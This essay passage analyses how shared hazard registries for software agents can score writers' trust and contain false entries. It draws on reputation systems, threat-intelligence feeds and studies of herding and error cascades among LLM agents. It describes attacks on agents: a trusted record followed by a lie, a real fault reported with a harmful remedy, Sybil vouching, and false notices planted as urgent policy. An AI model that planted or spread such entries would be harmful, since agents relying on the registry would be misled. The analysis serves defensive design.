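Unlike cars, software agents can often repeat the event. An agent that reads the entry about Stripe's status codes can send test payments and inspect the replies. It may have minutes to do this, while a car has a tenth of a second. Sybil identities can't affect the test, because it doesn't depend on how many accounts have confirmed the entry. Counting confirmations is much riskier for agents than for cars, since an extra account usually costs less than an extra certificate.

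But a clean test is weaker evidence than an empty patch of road. Suppose that the fault, if it exists, appears in 10% of test payments. The chance that ten tests in a row miss it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the reader gave the entry a 50% chance of being true beforehand, then after ten clean tests the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.35}{0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 26\%$$

That is still far above the 1% at which a one-minute precaution against a 100-minute loss becomes worthwhile. The calculation also holds only if the tests are independent, and they aren't if the agent runs all ten at the same quiet hour.

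Registries could borrow the distinction between free and unknown ground. An agent that used the service without trouble would record the software version, the region and the time of day. Those conditions would count as tested, and conditions nobody had tried would stay unknown. cq's confirmations cannot record these details. Flagging an entry as incorrect also lowers its confidence for every reader, even if the entry is wrong only for the version the flagging agent uses.

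Without such a record, honest agents will appear to contradict one another. A library may fail on Windows and work on Linux, so agents on the two systems can give opposite reports that are both correct. Cars have a mild form of this problem because their maps come from slightly different moments. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues added timing errors, their check found 60% of fake objects with the correction in step 2 and only 35% without it. A car's software can correct for the delay using the object's speed, but there is no formula for calculating a Windows result from a Linux one.

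An attacker can do something similar to the half-metre shift to agents by describing a real fault accurately and attaching a harmful remedy. In one entry, the attacker might correctly report that Stripe hides errors inside successful replies, then advise the reader to resend the payment whenever the reply is unclear, which could charge some customers twice. An agent that repeats the test will find the fault and may take this as confirmation of the whole entry. The agent should test the remedy separately, in an account where no real money moves, because the remedy is what changes its behaviour.

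Many entries cannot be tested. An agent cannot safely repeat a command that deleted a customer's data, or bring back an outage that ended last week. Agents outside a company cannot access a fault in its internal service. For these entries, the reader has to rely mostly on how reliable the writer has been before.

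## Scoring sources by their record

A registry can use a writer's past reports to compute a trust score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the writer's next report is to be true. Readers can safely act on the score only if it is calibrated. A score of 0.9 is calibrated if nine in ten reports from writers with that score prove true. If only six in ten do, a reader deciding whether to change payment companies, as in the earlier example, would change when it shouldn't, because the change is worthwhile only if the report is more than 80% likely to be true.

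To check calibration, the registry would group past reports by the writer's score at the time and count how many in each group were true. Calibrated scores can still be useless for telling reliable writers from unreliable ones. If 70% of all entries are true, a registry that gave every writer a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated.

### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online traders that needs only two counts. Applied to a registry, it works as follows. A source has an unknown long-run rate $\theta$ of true reports, and before it has reported anything, every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the source then makes $r$ right and $w$ wrong reports, the probability of that exact record is $\theta^r(1-\theta)^w$. By Bayes' rule, this expression also gives the relative weight of each value of $\theta$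 after the record is known. The score is the weighted average:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^r(1-\theta)^w\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^r(1-\theta)^w\,d\theta} = \frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

The last step uses the standard result that $\int_0^1 \theta^m(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta = m!\,n!/(m+n+1)!$. A new source scores 0.5, and a source with seven correct reports and one wrong one scores 8/10, or 0.8.

The score is calibrated if the sources' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a registry where nearly all writers are honest and accurate, a newcomer's score of 0.5 would be too low. The score also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A source with one right and one wrong report scores 0.5, and so does a source with 100 of each, although readers know far more about the second.

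### A good record followed by a lie

A source with 98 correct reports and no false ones scores 99/100, or 0.99. If its next report is false, the score falls only to 99/101, or 0.98. It would take 99 false reports to bring the score below 0.5.

An attacker can exploit record-based scoring by first building a good record. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and rating each other. One remedy in the paper is to give more weight to feedback on high-value transactions. When scoring a source, a registry could similarly give more weight to reports that recommend burdensome precautions, so that 98 true entries about trivial faults would not earn much trust for advice about payments.

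The score falls slowly because the plain beta model assumes that a source's behaviour never changes (ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2009). On that assumption, one false report after 98 true ones is probably a rare slip. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ each time they add a new result. The table compares no forgetting with a factor of 0.9.

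| | No forgetting | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 98 right reports | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Score after one false report | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| False reports needed to fall below 0.5 | 99 | 7 |
| True reports then needed to return to 0.9 | 801 | 31 |

Forgetting exposes the liar much sooner, but it makes honest sources look less reliable. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never add up to more than 10, so a source that has never been wrong cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 95%, no source can score high enough to justify it.

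Forgetting has a second drawback, shown in the last row of the table, because it also lets a liar regain trust sooner. *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) simulated a source that lied after five good tasks. Without forgetting, its score returned almost to the earlier peak after four more good tasks. With forgetting and a safeguard called a circuit breaker, the score recovered slowly. Since forgetting alone speeds up recovery in the beta formula, the circuit breaker was probably the main reason for the slow recovery.

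### Scores that depend on who vouches for whom

A registry may have too few results of its own to score every writer, but its members may have experience with one another. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used such experience to find reliable members of a file-sharing network. Each member divides its trust among the others according to how many good files it got from them. A member's overall trust depends on how much the others give it, and trust from a highly trusted member counts for more:

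$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here $t_j$ is member $j$'s overall trust and $c_{ij}$ is the share of member $i$'s trust that goes to $j$. The second term reserves a fraction $a$ of trust for a few members trusted from the start, and $p_j$ is $j$'s share of that fraction. Each member's trust depends on the others', so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

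Suppose the network trusts only A from the start, $a$ is 0.2, and A and B give all their trust to each other. An attacker controls X and Y, which vouch only for each other. X and Y end up with zero trust, however often they vouch for each other. But if X does some honest work for B, and B gives it 10% of its trust, X and Y together end up with 15% of all the trust in the network. If X had passed its trust on to A instead of Y, X would have ended up with only 3%.

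EigenTrust is also vulnerable because it treats a member's good files as a sign of good judgement about other members. An agent could write accurate entries and still vouch carelessly. Readers also cannot use the trust values as probabilities, because they add up to 1 across all members. Each of 1,000 equally reliable members would have a value of 0.001. These values can help a reader rank writers, but not decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

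Another approach is to discard ratings that disagree with the majority. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) points out that this fails against an attacker with enough Sybil identities, because the filter then removes the honest ratings.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

A reliable source can make an implausible claim, and the beta score does not account for that. Intelligence analysts use the Admiralty code to grade the source and the claim separately. They give the source a letter, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the claim a number, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means they cannot judge the source or the claim, respectively.

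If a writer with 98 accurate reports claims that Stripe loses every second payment, an analyst might grade the report A5, meaning a reliable source but an improbable claim. The beta score would be 0.99 whatever the report claimed. The code also separates a newcomer, graded F, from a source known to be wrong half the time. But its grades are defined in words, so two analysts may mean different things by "usually reliable", and nobody can check their calibration until they attach numbers.

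The STIX format for threat intelligence can record some of these judgements. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a record that contains the network address of a server controlling a piece of malware, the time, the producer's name and a rule that lets security software detect traffic to the server. In version 2.1, which the standards body OASIS approved in June 2021, a producer can add a confidence score from 0 to 100.

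Other organisations can respond with separate records. A sighting reports that they have seen the threat themselves, and an opinion states whether they agree with the original record. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* separately tests whether products can share confidence, sightings and opinions. A cq confirmation doesn't distinguish a sighting from an opinion. STIX can convert the Admiralty code's numbers into confidence values ("probably true" becomes 70), but it has no equivalent for the letters. Each reader has to keep its own score for each producer.

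Most shared records are simpler than the format allows. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects published between 2014 and 2023. More than 90% were malware signatures or web addresses. Only 0.09% of the indicators (records of signs of an attack) included a detection rule. In 19% of the records about attackers, the attacker field held an incorrect value, but this figure measures misuse of the format rather than false accusations.

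### How well threat feeds perform

Early comparisons of feeds gave poor results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) followed 47 feeds of network addresses for almost eight months. In four of six categories, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The feeds that listed scanners, which are computers that probe the internet for weaknesses, together covered less than 2% of the scanners that a large monitoring network had detected. They typically listed a scanner one to three days after that network first detected it. The researchers had no list of truly malicious addresses to measure accuracy against, so they looked for obvious mistakes and found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox.

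Expensive feeds had similar gaps. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where feeds cost upwards of $100,000 a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When both listed the same indicator, one vendor listed it about a month after the other, on average.

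Recent studies still find little overlap. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three public lists of dangerous domain names. Two of the lists shared 55,451 names, but only 665 appeared on all three. In a week of traffic from a research and education network, users looked up 1.79 million different names. The lists matched 27, 2,907 and 236 of them. One list blocked a frequently used name that another list's curator had deliberately allowed. The lists seldom included reasons for their entries, and their curators meant different things by "threat".

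Coverage varies widely by service. *BotScan* (2026) identified 183 live servers that controlled networks of hijacked devices. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 144 of them, and the public list URLhaus had 132. IBM's X-Force flagged only 30 and rated the other 153 as benign. In *ReDence* (2026), four services that protect web users recognised 15% to 20% of 4,042 scam sites at first, and 31% to 46% a week after the researchers reported them. Both studies treated their own detections as correct, so any mistakes in those detections would make the services look worse than they are.

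The feeds are sometimes fast. *TIBlender* (2026) collected signs of attacks from social media, and 1,126 of its findings also appeared in six public feeds. TIBlender was first for only 18.7% of these shared findings.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a warning precedes a real attack by comparing 54 attacks on services such as power and healthcare with 12 security problems that led to no publicly reported harm. The table shows five of the ten kinds of source it rates.

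| Source | Attacks flagged (of 54) | Harmless cases flagged (of 12) | Attacks as a share of flagged cases | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' research | 42 | 4 | 91% | 24 days |
| US-CERT alerts | 15 | 0 | 100% | 32 days |
| US list of exploited flaws | 9 | 4 | 69% | 24 days |
| National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 50% | 62 days |
| US industrial control advisories | 4 | 8 | 33% | 420 days |

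These shares would be poor trust scores because they depend on the mix of attacks and harmless cases. With equal numbers of each, the share for security companies would fall from 91% to 70%, and the share for the National Vulnerability Database from 50% to 18%. The study left out attacks that no public source had flagged by the day they happened, so the sources' true coverage is probably lower.

Emeksiz and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last two rows to the sources' purpose. The National Vulnerability Database exists to list flaws, and a description of a flaw can be accurate even if nobody exploits it. A registry therefore has to decide what counts as a correct report before it scores sources. An entry about Stripe's status codes might count as correct if the fault exists, or only if the fault would have affected the reader.

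### Why agreement is a poor test of a feed

When there is no list of true threats to check a feed against, its agreement with other feeds is an easy but imperfect measure of its accuracy. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a system that applies a similar measure to individual records, treating the number of feeds that list an indicator as a sign that it is right.

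Accurate feeds can share very few entries. Suppose 100,000 malicious addresses are active, and two feeds each find 1,000 of them independently. On average, only 10 addresses will appear in both, although every entry is correct. If one feed invented half its entries, about five would appear in both. A reader couldn't distinguish that feed from an accurate one that watches a different part of the internet, because nobody knows how many malicious addresses there are.

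Scoring feeds by how much they agree with each other also rewards copying and penalises the first feed to report a new threat. Li, Dunn and colleagues found that 93% of one feed's addresses also appeared in a larger feed, but could not establish whether the smaller feed had copied them.

Sources may also disagree because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners' results on 67,453 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents can download. Of the skills that received any warning, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Among the skills that the registry finally judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector, another of the scanners, flagged 6.8%. Among those judged merely suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%.

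VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. A language model made the final judgements after seeing the scanners' results, so we can't tell from these figures which scanner was more accurate. But they suggest that a registry should score a source separately for each kind of claim. An agent could be excellent at finding faults in payment services but poor at judging whether a library is secure.

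### SuperLocalMemory's trust score

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that several agents on one computer can share, with a trust score for each agent. The software raises an agent's score by 0.01 for consistent writes, 0.015 for a verified recall and 0.02 for a low error rate. It subtracts 0.02 for writes that contradict other content, 0.025 for an unusual burst of activity and 0.03 for flagged content. It divides each change by $1 + 0.01n$, where $n$ is the number of earlier signals about the agent, so each new signal has less effect on an agent with a long history. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

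Bhardwaj tested the idea on simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. Honest agents ended with a score of about 0.95, and an agent that added false content ended with 0.05. Another agent behaved normally for 100 operations, then began adding contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold for blocking. But if each false write had the same effect, the agent would have made about 77 of them before it was blocked.

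The test used a beta score that started at 0.67, but the rule described above starts every agent at 1.0. Under that rule, a new agent that only contradicted the store could make about 42 false writes before losing access.

More fundamentally, the signals don't directly measure whether an entry is true. A false warning about a new product may contradict nothing in the store, so the software could treat it as consistent and raise the writer's score. The simulated attacker that turned hostile was easier to catch because its content was contradictory. The store also labels each entry with its writer's score at the time of writing, so that attacker's first false entries would carry a score of about 0.9 even after the software had blocked the attacker.

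### When a heeded warning leaves no evidence

To score writers on accuracy, someone has to find out which reports were true, and following a warning often makes that impossible. A firewall that blocks a listed address never receives the traffic that would show whether the address was hostile. An agent that switches from Stripe to another payment company because of a registry entry never learns whether Stripe would have lost its payments.

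How much evidence the registry loses depends on the precaution. An agent that keeps using Stripe but checks each reply for an error message will still find out whether the errors occur, while one that avoids the hazard by changing payment companies will not. Avoiding a hazard often costs more than checking for it, so the registry may get the least feedback on the warnings that most need an accurate score.

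Suppose a true warning reaches 1,000 agents, and the hazard would affect 2% of those that ignored the warning. If 950 heed it and 50 ignore it, the chance that none of the 50 meets the hazard is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If the registry treats an absence of harm reports as proof of a false alarm, it will often penalise an honest writer. If it instead counts the 950 safe agents as confirmations, a false warning heeded by as many agents would also get 950 confirmations. If it counts neither the absence of reports nor the safe agents, a new writer's score may stay near 0.5 indefinitely.

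The feed studies have versions of this problem. In ReDence, the share of scam sites that were unavailable rose from 17.7% to 41.3% in the week after the researchers reported them. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise their reports had caused, and anyone who checked the sites later would have found many of them gone. Emeksiz and colleagues concede that a lack of publicly reported harm is an imperfect sign that no attack took place. Defenders may also have fixed some of the "harmless" flaws because a source had warned them, in which case the study would count a successful warning against the source.

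A registry can partly remedy this by checking a sample of entries, whether or not readers acted on them. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) measures a feed's accuracy as the share of sampled items that prove correct in a periodic review. The sample should be random, since reviewing only the entries that readers complain about would overstate the error rate. If 90 of 100 sampled entries are true, the share for the whole feed is probably between 83% and 94%. Most agents would write far fewer than 100 entries, so a registry might have to score groups of agents, such as all those that run on the same model.

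Readers can also test sources on questions they can already answer. A bank in the study by Bouwman and colleagues asked four vendors separately about an attacker it was dealing with, then compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times and chose those two.

Both methods work only for claims that someone can check. An attacker could report accurately on every fault that a reviewer can reproduce and lie only about the rest. The attacker would have an excellent score, and readers would rely on that score most for the claims they could not test.

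## How one wrong entry spreads through a group

When a false entry passes every check and its writer has a good score, the damage depends on how many agents adopt the claim and pass it on. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a group can settle on a wrong belief even if every member is honest and reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, each agent follows the choices of those before it, regardless of its own evidence.

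### Choices that hide the evidence

Suppose agents decide one after another whether to avoid a new version of a library that may have a fault that corrupts data. Before any tests, there is a 50% chance that the fault exists. Avoiding the library does half as much harm as running into the fault, so an agent should avoid it if the fault is more likely than not. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. It can see earlier agents' choices but not their test results.

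The first agent follows its test. The second makes the same choice if its own test agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is evenly balanced. If both avoid the library, the odds that the fault exists are about 3 to 1. A third agent whose test finds no fault should still avoid the library, since that result only lowers the probability of a fault to 57%. The third agent's choice therefore doesn't depend on its test, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position, as is every agent after that. If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third follows its own test, as the first did.

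Suppose the fault is real. The first two agents both avoid the library with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both use it with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, and the next two agents face the same odds. The chance that the group ends in the wrong cascade is therefore

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 25\%$$

An agent relying only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so a group of any size does little better than a single member. Cascades also start early. The chance that none has started after ten agents is $0.21^5$, or about 0.04%.

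A wrong entry is much less likely to last if agents can see the earlier test results. A majority of 25 results is wrong only 1.7% of the time, and the error rate keeps falling as agents add more results. The group may still start out wrong, but contrary results accumulate until later agents change their conclusion.

A registry should therefore record observations as well as conclusions. A later agent can add an observation such as "Twenty imports on Linux, three of which lost rows" to its own, but it can't do that with a conclusion such as "Avoid version 3". The entry can still recommend an action, provided that the observation has its own field. cq's confirmations have no such field. Entries should also be short, since Kim and colleagues found that agents gained less from raw logs than from brief lessons.

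An attacker could start a cascade in this model by making the first two choices. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick at an online auction, where a seller's agents bid against one another so that a real buyer concludes the item is valuable.

A cascade is easy to break if readers know how little evidence supports it. After 1,000 agents have avoided the library, the odds that it is faulty are still only about 3 to 1. One published test that found no fault would lower those odds enough for the next agent to follow its own test again. But a reader that mistook the 1,000 choices for 1,000 separate tests would ignore the new result.

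### Models that see a running count

Language models make this kind of mistake when they can see what others have chosen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 newly written ones. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Each group used a single model. The researchers tested 13 models, with eight groups of 720 agents for each way of displaying the counts.

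When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently. For all 13 models, when the list also put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent popularity did. Similar groups of people corrected themselves in Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. In 15 of its 16 groups, popularity moved closer to independent judgement in the second half. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero when popular songs came first.

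The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked. More capable models also herded less. But cq's confirmations are the same kind of running count, and early entries would gain a further advantage if its search ranked entries by confirmations.

Songs are a matter of taste, so a group that converges on one isn't necessarily wrong. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 models on questions with correct answers, and all of them made errors more often under social influence. Some models later corrected themselves, while others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept the false belief.

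*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that experiments with vote tallies exaggerate herding. A list of how many agents chose each answer looks so much like a classic psychology experiment that strong models recognise it and behave accordingly. When agents had to infer one another's opinions from a discussion, herding shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. This objection may partly apply to the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, which used real earlier choices but still presented them as totals. Totals seem to cause the most herding, which is another reason for a registry to show readers what other agents observed.

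### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads among agents that work as a team and read one another's messages. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$. In the next round, this becomes

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

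Here $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, and $\beta$ is the chance that a message containing it persuades a reader. $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that no message persuades the agent. If $\beta$ is 0.26 and three teammates repeat the claim, an agent adopts it with probability $1 - 0.74^3$, or about 59%.

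While few agents hold the claim, their number changes by a factor of about $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$ each round. $A$ is the table of all the values $a_{ij}$. $\rho(A)$, its spectral radius, is the factor by which the network multiplies exposure to the claim in each round once growth has settled into a steady pattern. It is 3 if four agents all read one another, and about 1.73 if three workers exchange messages only with a manager. The error grows if

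$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.26 and $\delta$ at 0.10 for one team of four agents that all read one another. The left side is then 0.78, far above the right side.

The condition doesn't cover teams arranged in a one-way chain, where each agent passes its work to the next and no message returns to an earlier agent. In such a chain, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet the error spread to most or all members of both chain-shaped teams tested. The condition misses errors that pass through each agent once because it identifies only those that can sustain themselves.

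Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. They put one error, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, into the standing instructions of one agent in a team of three or four. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the error.

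This was close to a worst case, because agents normally treat their standing instructions as authoritative. A false claim sent as an ordinary message instead reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. But when the claim looked like company policy or an urgent security notice, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. This is worrying for hazard registries because they normally contain urgent warnings, so a false entry would have a persuasive form without any extra work by the attacker.

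How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks built around a manager, an error that began with the manager infected the whole team. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A registry is more like the manager, since every agent reads from it.

The later an error is corrected, the more work there is to repair. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step, it had affected one round of work on average, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. These figures measure how much work the error affected, not whether agents became more reluctant to give it up. Some separate evidence suggests that errors outlast their source. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which false testimony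 persisted among honest agents after the deceiver had left. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing what an agent had stored worked better than repairing only the later questions and feedback that the error had affected.

### The growth condition for a registry

In a registry, agents influence one another through the shared store instead of by direct messages. Xie and colleagues do not cover this case, but their reasoning extends to it. The condition below is derived from their model and is not an experimental result.

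Suppose that $n$ agents both read and write. In a given round, $h$ false copies of a claim are in the store and $l$ agents believe it. While $l$ is small compared with $n$, the averages change as follows:

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\delta_h)\,h_t + w\,l_t$$

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\delta_l)\,l_t + n\,r\,h_t$$

Here $w$ is the chance that a misled agent gets a new copy stored in one round, and $r$ is the chance that an agent reads a given copy and adopts it. Each round, the store removes a share $\delta_h$ of the false copies, and a share $\delta_l$ of the misled agents drop the claim.

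One false copy stays in the store for $1/\delta_h$ rounds on average and misleads $nr$ agents in each. Each of them stays misled for $1/\delta_l$ rounds and adds $w$ copies per round. Each copy therefore leads to $nwr/(\delta_h\delta_l)$ new ones, and the error grows if that number is above 1:

$$n\,w\,r > \delta_h\,\delta_l$$

Suppose there are 100 agents, $r$ is 0.2 and both removal rates are 0.5. One copy lasts two rounds and misleads 20 agents in each, or 40 in all. Those agents stay misled for two rounds and together add 80$w$ copies. $w$ must stay below 1/80, or 0.0125, to keep the error from growing.

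With 10,000 agents, the limit falls to 0.000125. Faster removal helps only a little, because even if the store and the agents dropped the error after a single round, $w$ would still have to stay below 0.0005. A large registry therefore has to stop agents from republishing what they have read. (The relevant $n$ is the number of agents whose searches might return the entry, which may be far smaller than the number of members.)

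Keeping $w$ low doesn't prevent the initial damage. A single false entry would mislead about 33 of the 100 agents before the store removed it, even if agents never republished the claim.

Banning agents from writing back would also be a blunt remedy. When Li and colleagues did this in their benchmark of shared memory, using a store that accepted everything, the store lost most of what agents running closed models had contributed, but it lost at most one false entry. A narrower rule would only stop agents from republishing what they had retrieved from the registry. Confirmations need the same rule, because an agent that confirms an entry it has only read can keep a false copy in the registry even if it adds no new one. In the model, such confirmations lower $\delta_h$.

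The model also assumes that $r$ stays constant. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that an agent's response can depend on how many others have acted, even when the proportion is the same. Agents saw a political post and were told how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. When 2 of 10 had shared it, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

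The agents ran on the small model Mistral 7B and had instructions to maximise engagement, so these rates wouldn't carry over to a registry. If the pattern did carry over, a false entry could spread slowly until it had enough confirmations, then quickly. Baumann and Starnini accurately predicted most cascades among 1,000 agents from measurements of individual agents. An operator could do something similar by showing one agent the same false entry with 1, 10 and 100 confirmations and measuring $r$ each time.

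### Tracing and blocking false claims

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents and records each claim's history in what they call a lineage graph. The software splits a message into separate claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It passes on a claim that follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the software returns the message to its writer with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction. Other claims count as uncertain, and the treatment of these depends on the mode:

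- Speed mode passes them on with a warning label and never treats them as confirmed.
- Balanced mode checks those that come from influential agents, such as one that summarises the team's work.
- Strict mode checks all of them against outside evidence.

The table compares these modes with three simpler defences, using averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A result is usable if it completes the task without the error.

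| Defence | Error kept out of the final result | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
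| Lineage graph, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as speed mode to keep the error out of another 5% of runs. Speed mode is the better default unless an error would be very harmful. However, some results were worse than the averages. On the framework LangGraph, speed mode kept out only 58% of the false claims framed as company policy.

When Xie and colleagues let the software identify false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% with no defence. A registry that lowers a disputed entry's confidence but still returns it to readers may also do little to stop an error from spreading.

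The defence would be harder to use on new hazards. In these tests, the software could check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and each task had a known answer. A report of a real new hazard usually neither follows from confirmed claims nor contradicts them, and there may be no outside evidence to check, so it would remain uncertain in every mode. Speed mode's approach still suits a registry, because the warning would reach readers at once but couldn't be used to support other entries.

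### When agents correct one another

Interaction can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models took turns answering questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each revised the earlier answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims less supported by the evidence. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

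Agents corrected 35% of the unsupported claims they received from the previous agent, weakened another 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the others disappeared from the answer, so some of the improvement came from saying less. Factual accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

The order of the models may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, apparently always went first in the main test, and Llama 3 70B, which had the best, always went last in chains of three. When GPT-5.3 went last in a separate comparison, the final scores were 0.33 and 0.34. Both are still better than the 0.42 it scored alone, so the interaction probably helped too.

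An attacker can make discussion increase errors instead of reducing them. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without an attack, errors shrank to 0.94 times their starting level. They grew to 1.12 times that level under a coordinated attack, 1.28 times when the attacker planted false claims, and 1.45 times when it corrupted the part of the system that judged the answers. Error growth under attack also depended on the shape of the network. Errors grew to 1.18 times their starting level when agents sat in a ring and saw only their neighbours' answers, and to 1.45 times when a few agents were connected to most of the others.

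Jamshidi's defence gave less weight to unreliable agents, temporarily excluded the worst of them and checked claims against outside sources. It lowered the growth factor to 0.94 in the ring, but errors still grew by a factor of 1.12 in the network with a few well-connected agents. A registry is at least as centralised as that network, so it shouldn't rely on such a defence alone.

These results probably differ from those in *From Spark to Fire* largely because of what the agents already knew. A model can use its training to correct a false claim about photosynthesis, but not a false claim that a company has moved a data source. Most registry entries are like the second claim.

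### When every reader takes the same detour

Even a true entry can do damage if too many agents follow it at once. Suppose a broken-down lorry delays every car on a main road by 10 minutes, and 1,000 cars approach in the next hour. A side road is normally as fast as the main road, but it can carry only 600 cars an hour. The table shows what happens as more cars take the side road.

| Cars that take the side road | Average delay there | Average delay on the main road | Total delay |
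|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| 600 | None | 10 minutes | 4,000 minutes |
| 800 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | No cars | 20,000 minutes |

If every car follows the warning, the total delay is twice what it would be without one. Common knowledge of the warning doesn't solve the problem, because drivers who expect others to take the side road would keep choosing it until it was no faster than the main road. That happens at 800 cars, when the warning saves no time.

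To get the full benefit, someone has to divide the traffic. A roadside station could pick cars at random, giving each a 60% chance of being told to take the detour. About 600 cars would then take it, give or take 30.

If an entry reports that Stripe is failing and recommends another payment company, thousands of software agents may switch within a minute and overload it. The registry could list several alternatives and assign one to each agent at random. It shouldn't let the agents choose, because copies of the same model that read the same entry may well choose the same option. For precautions that use no shared resource, such as checking each reply for an error message, the registry can recommend the same one to every agent.

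Displaying how many agents have already switched may be simpler, but it could add to the crowding instead of helping later agents avoid it. The models in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment treated a high count as a recommendation, and agents that did the same here would join the crowd.

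## False alarms and excessive caution

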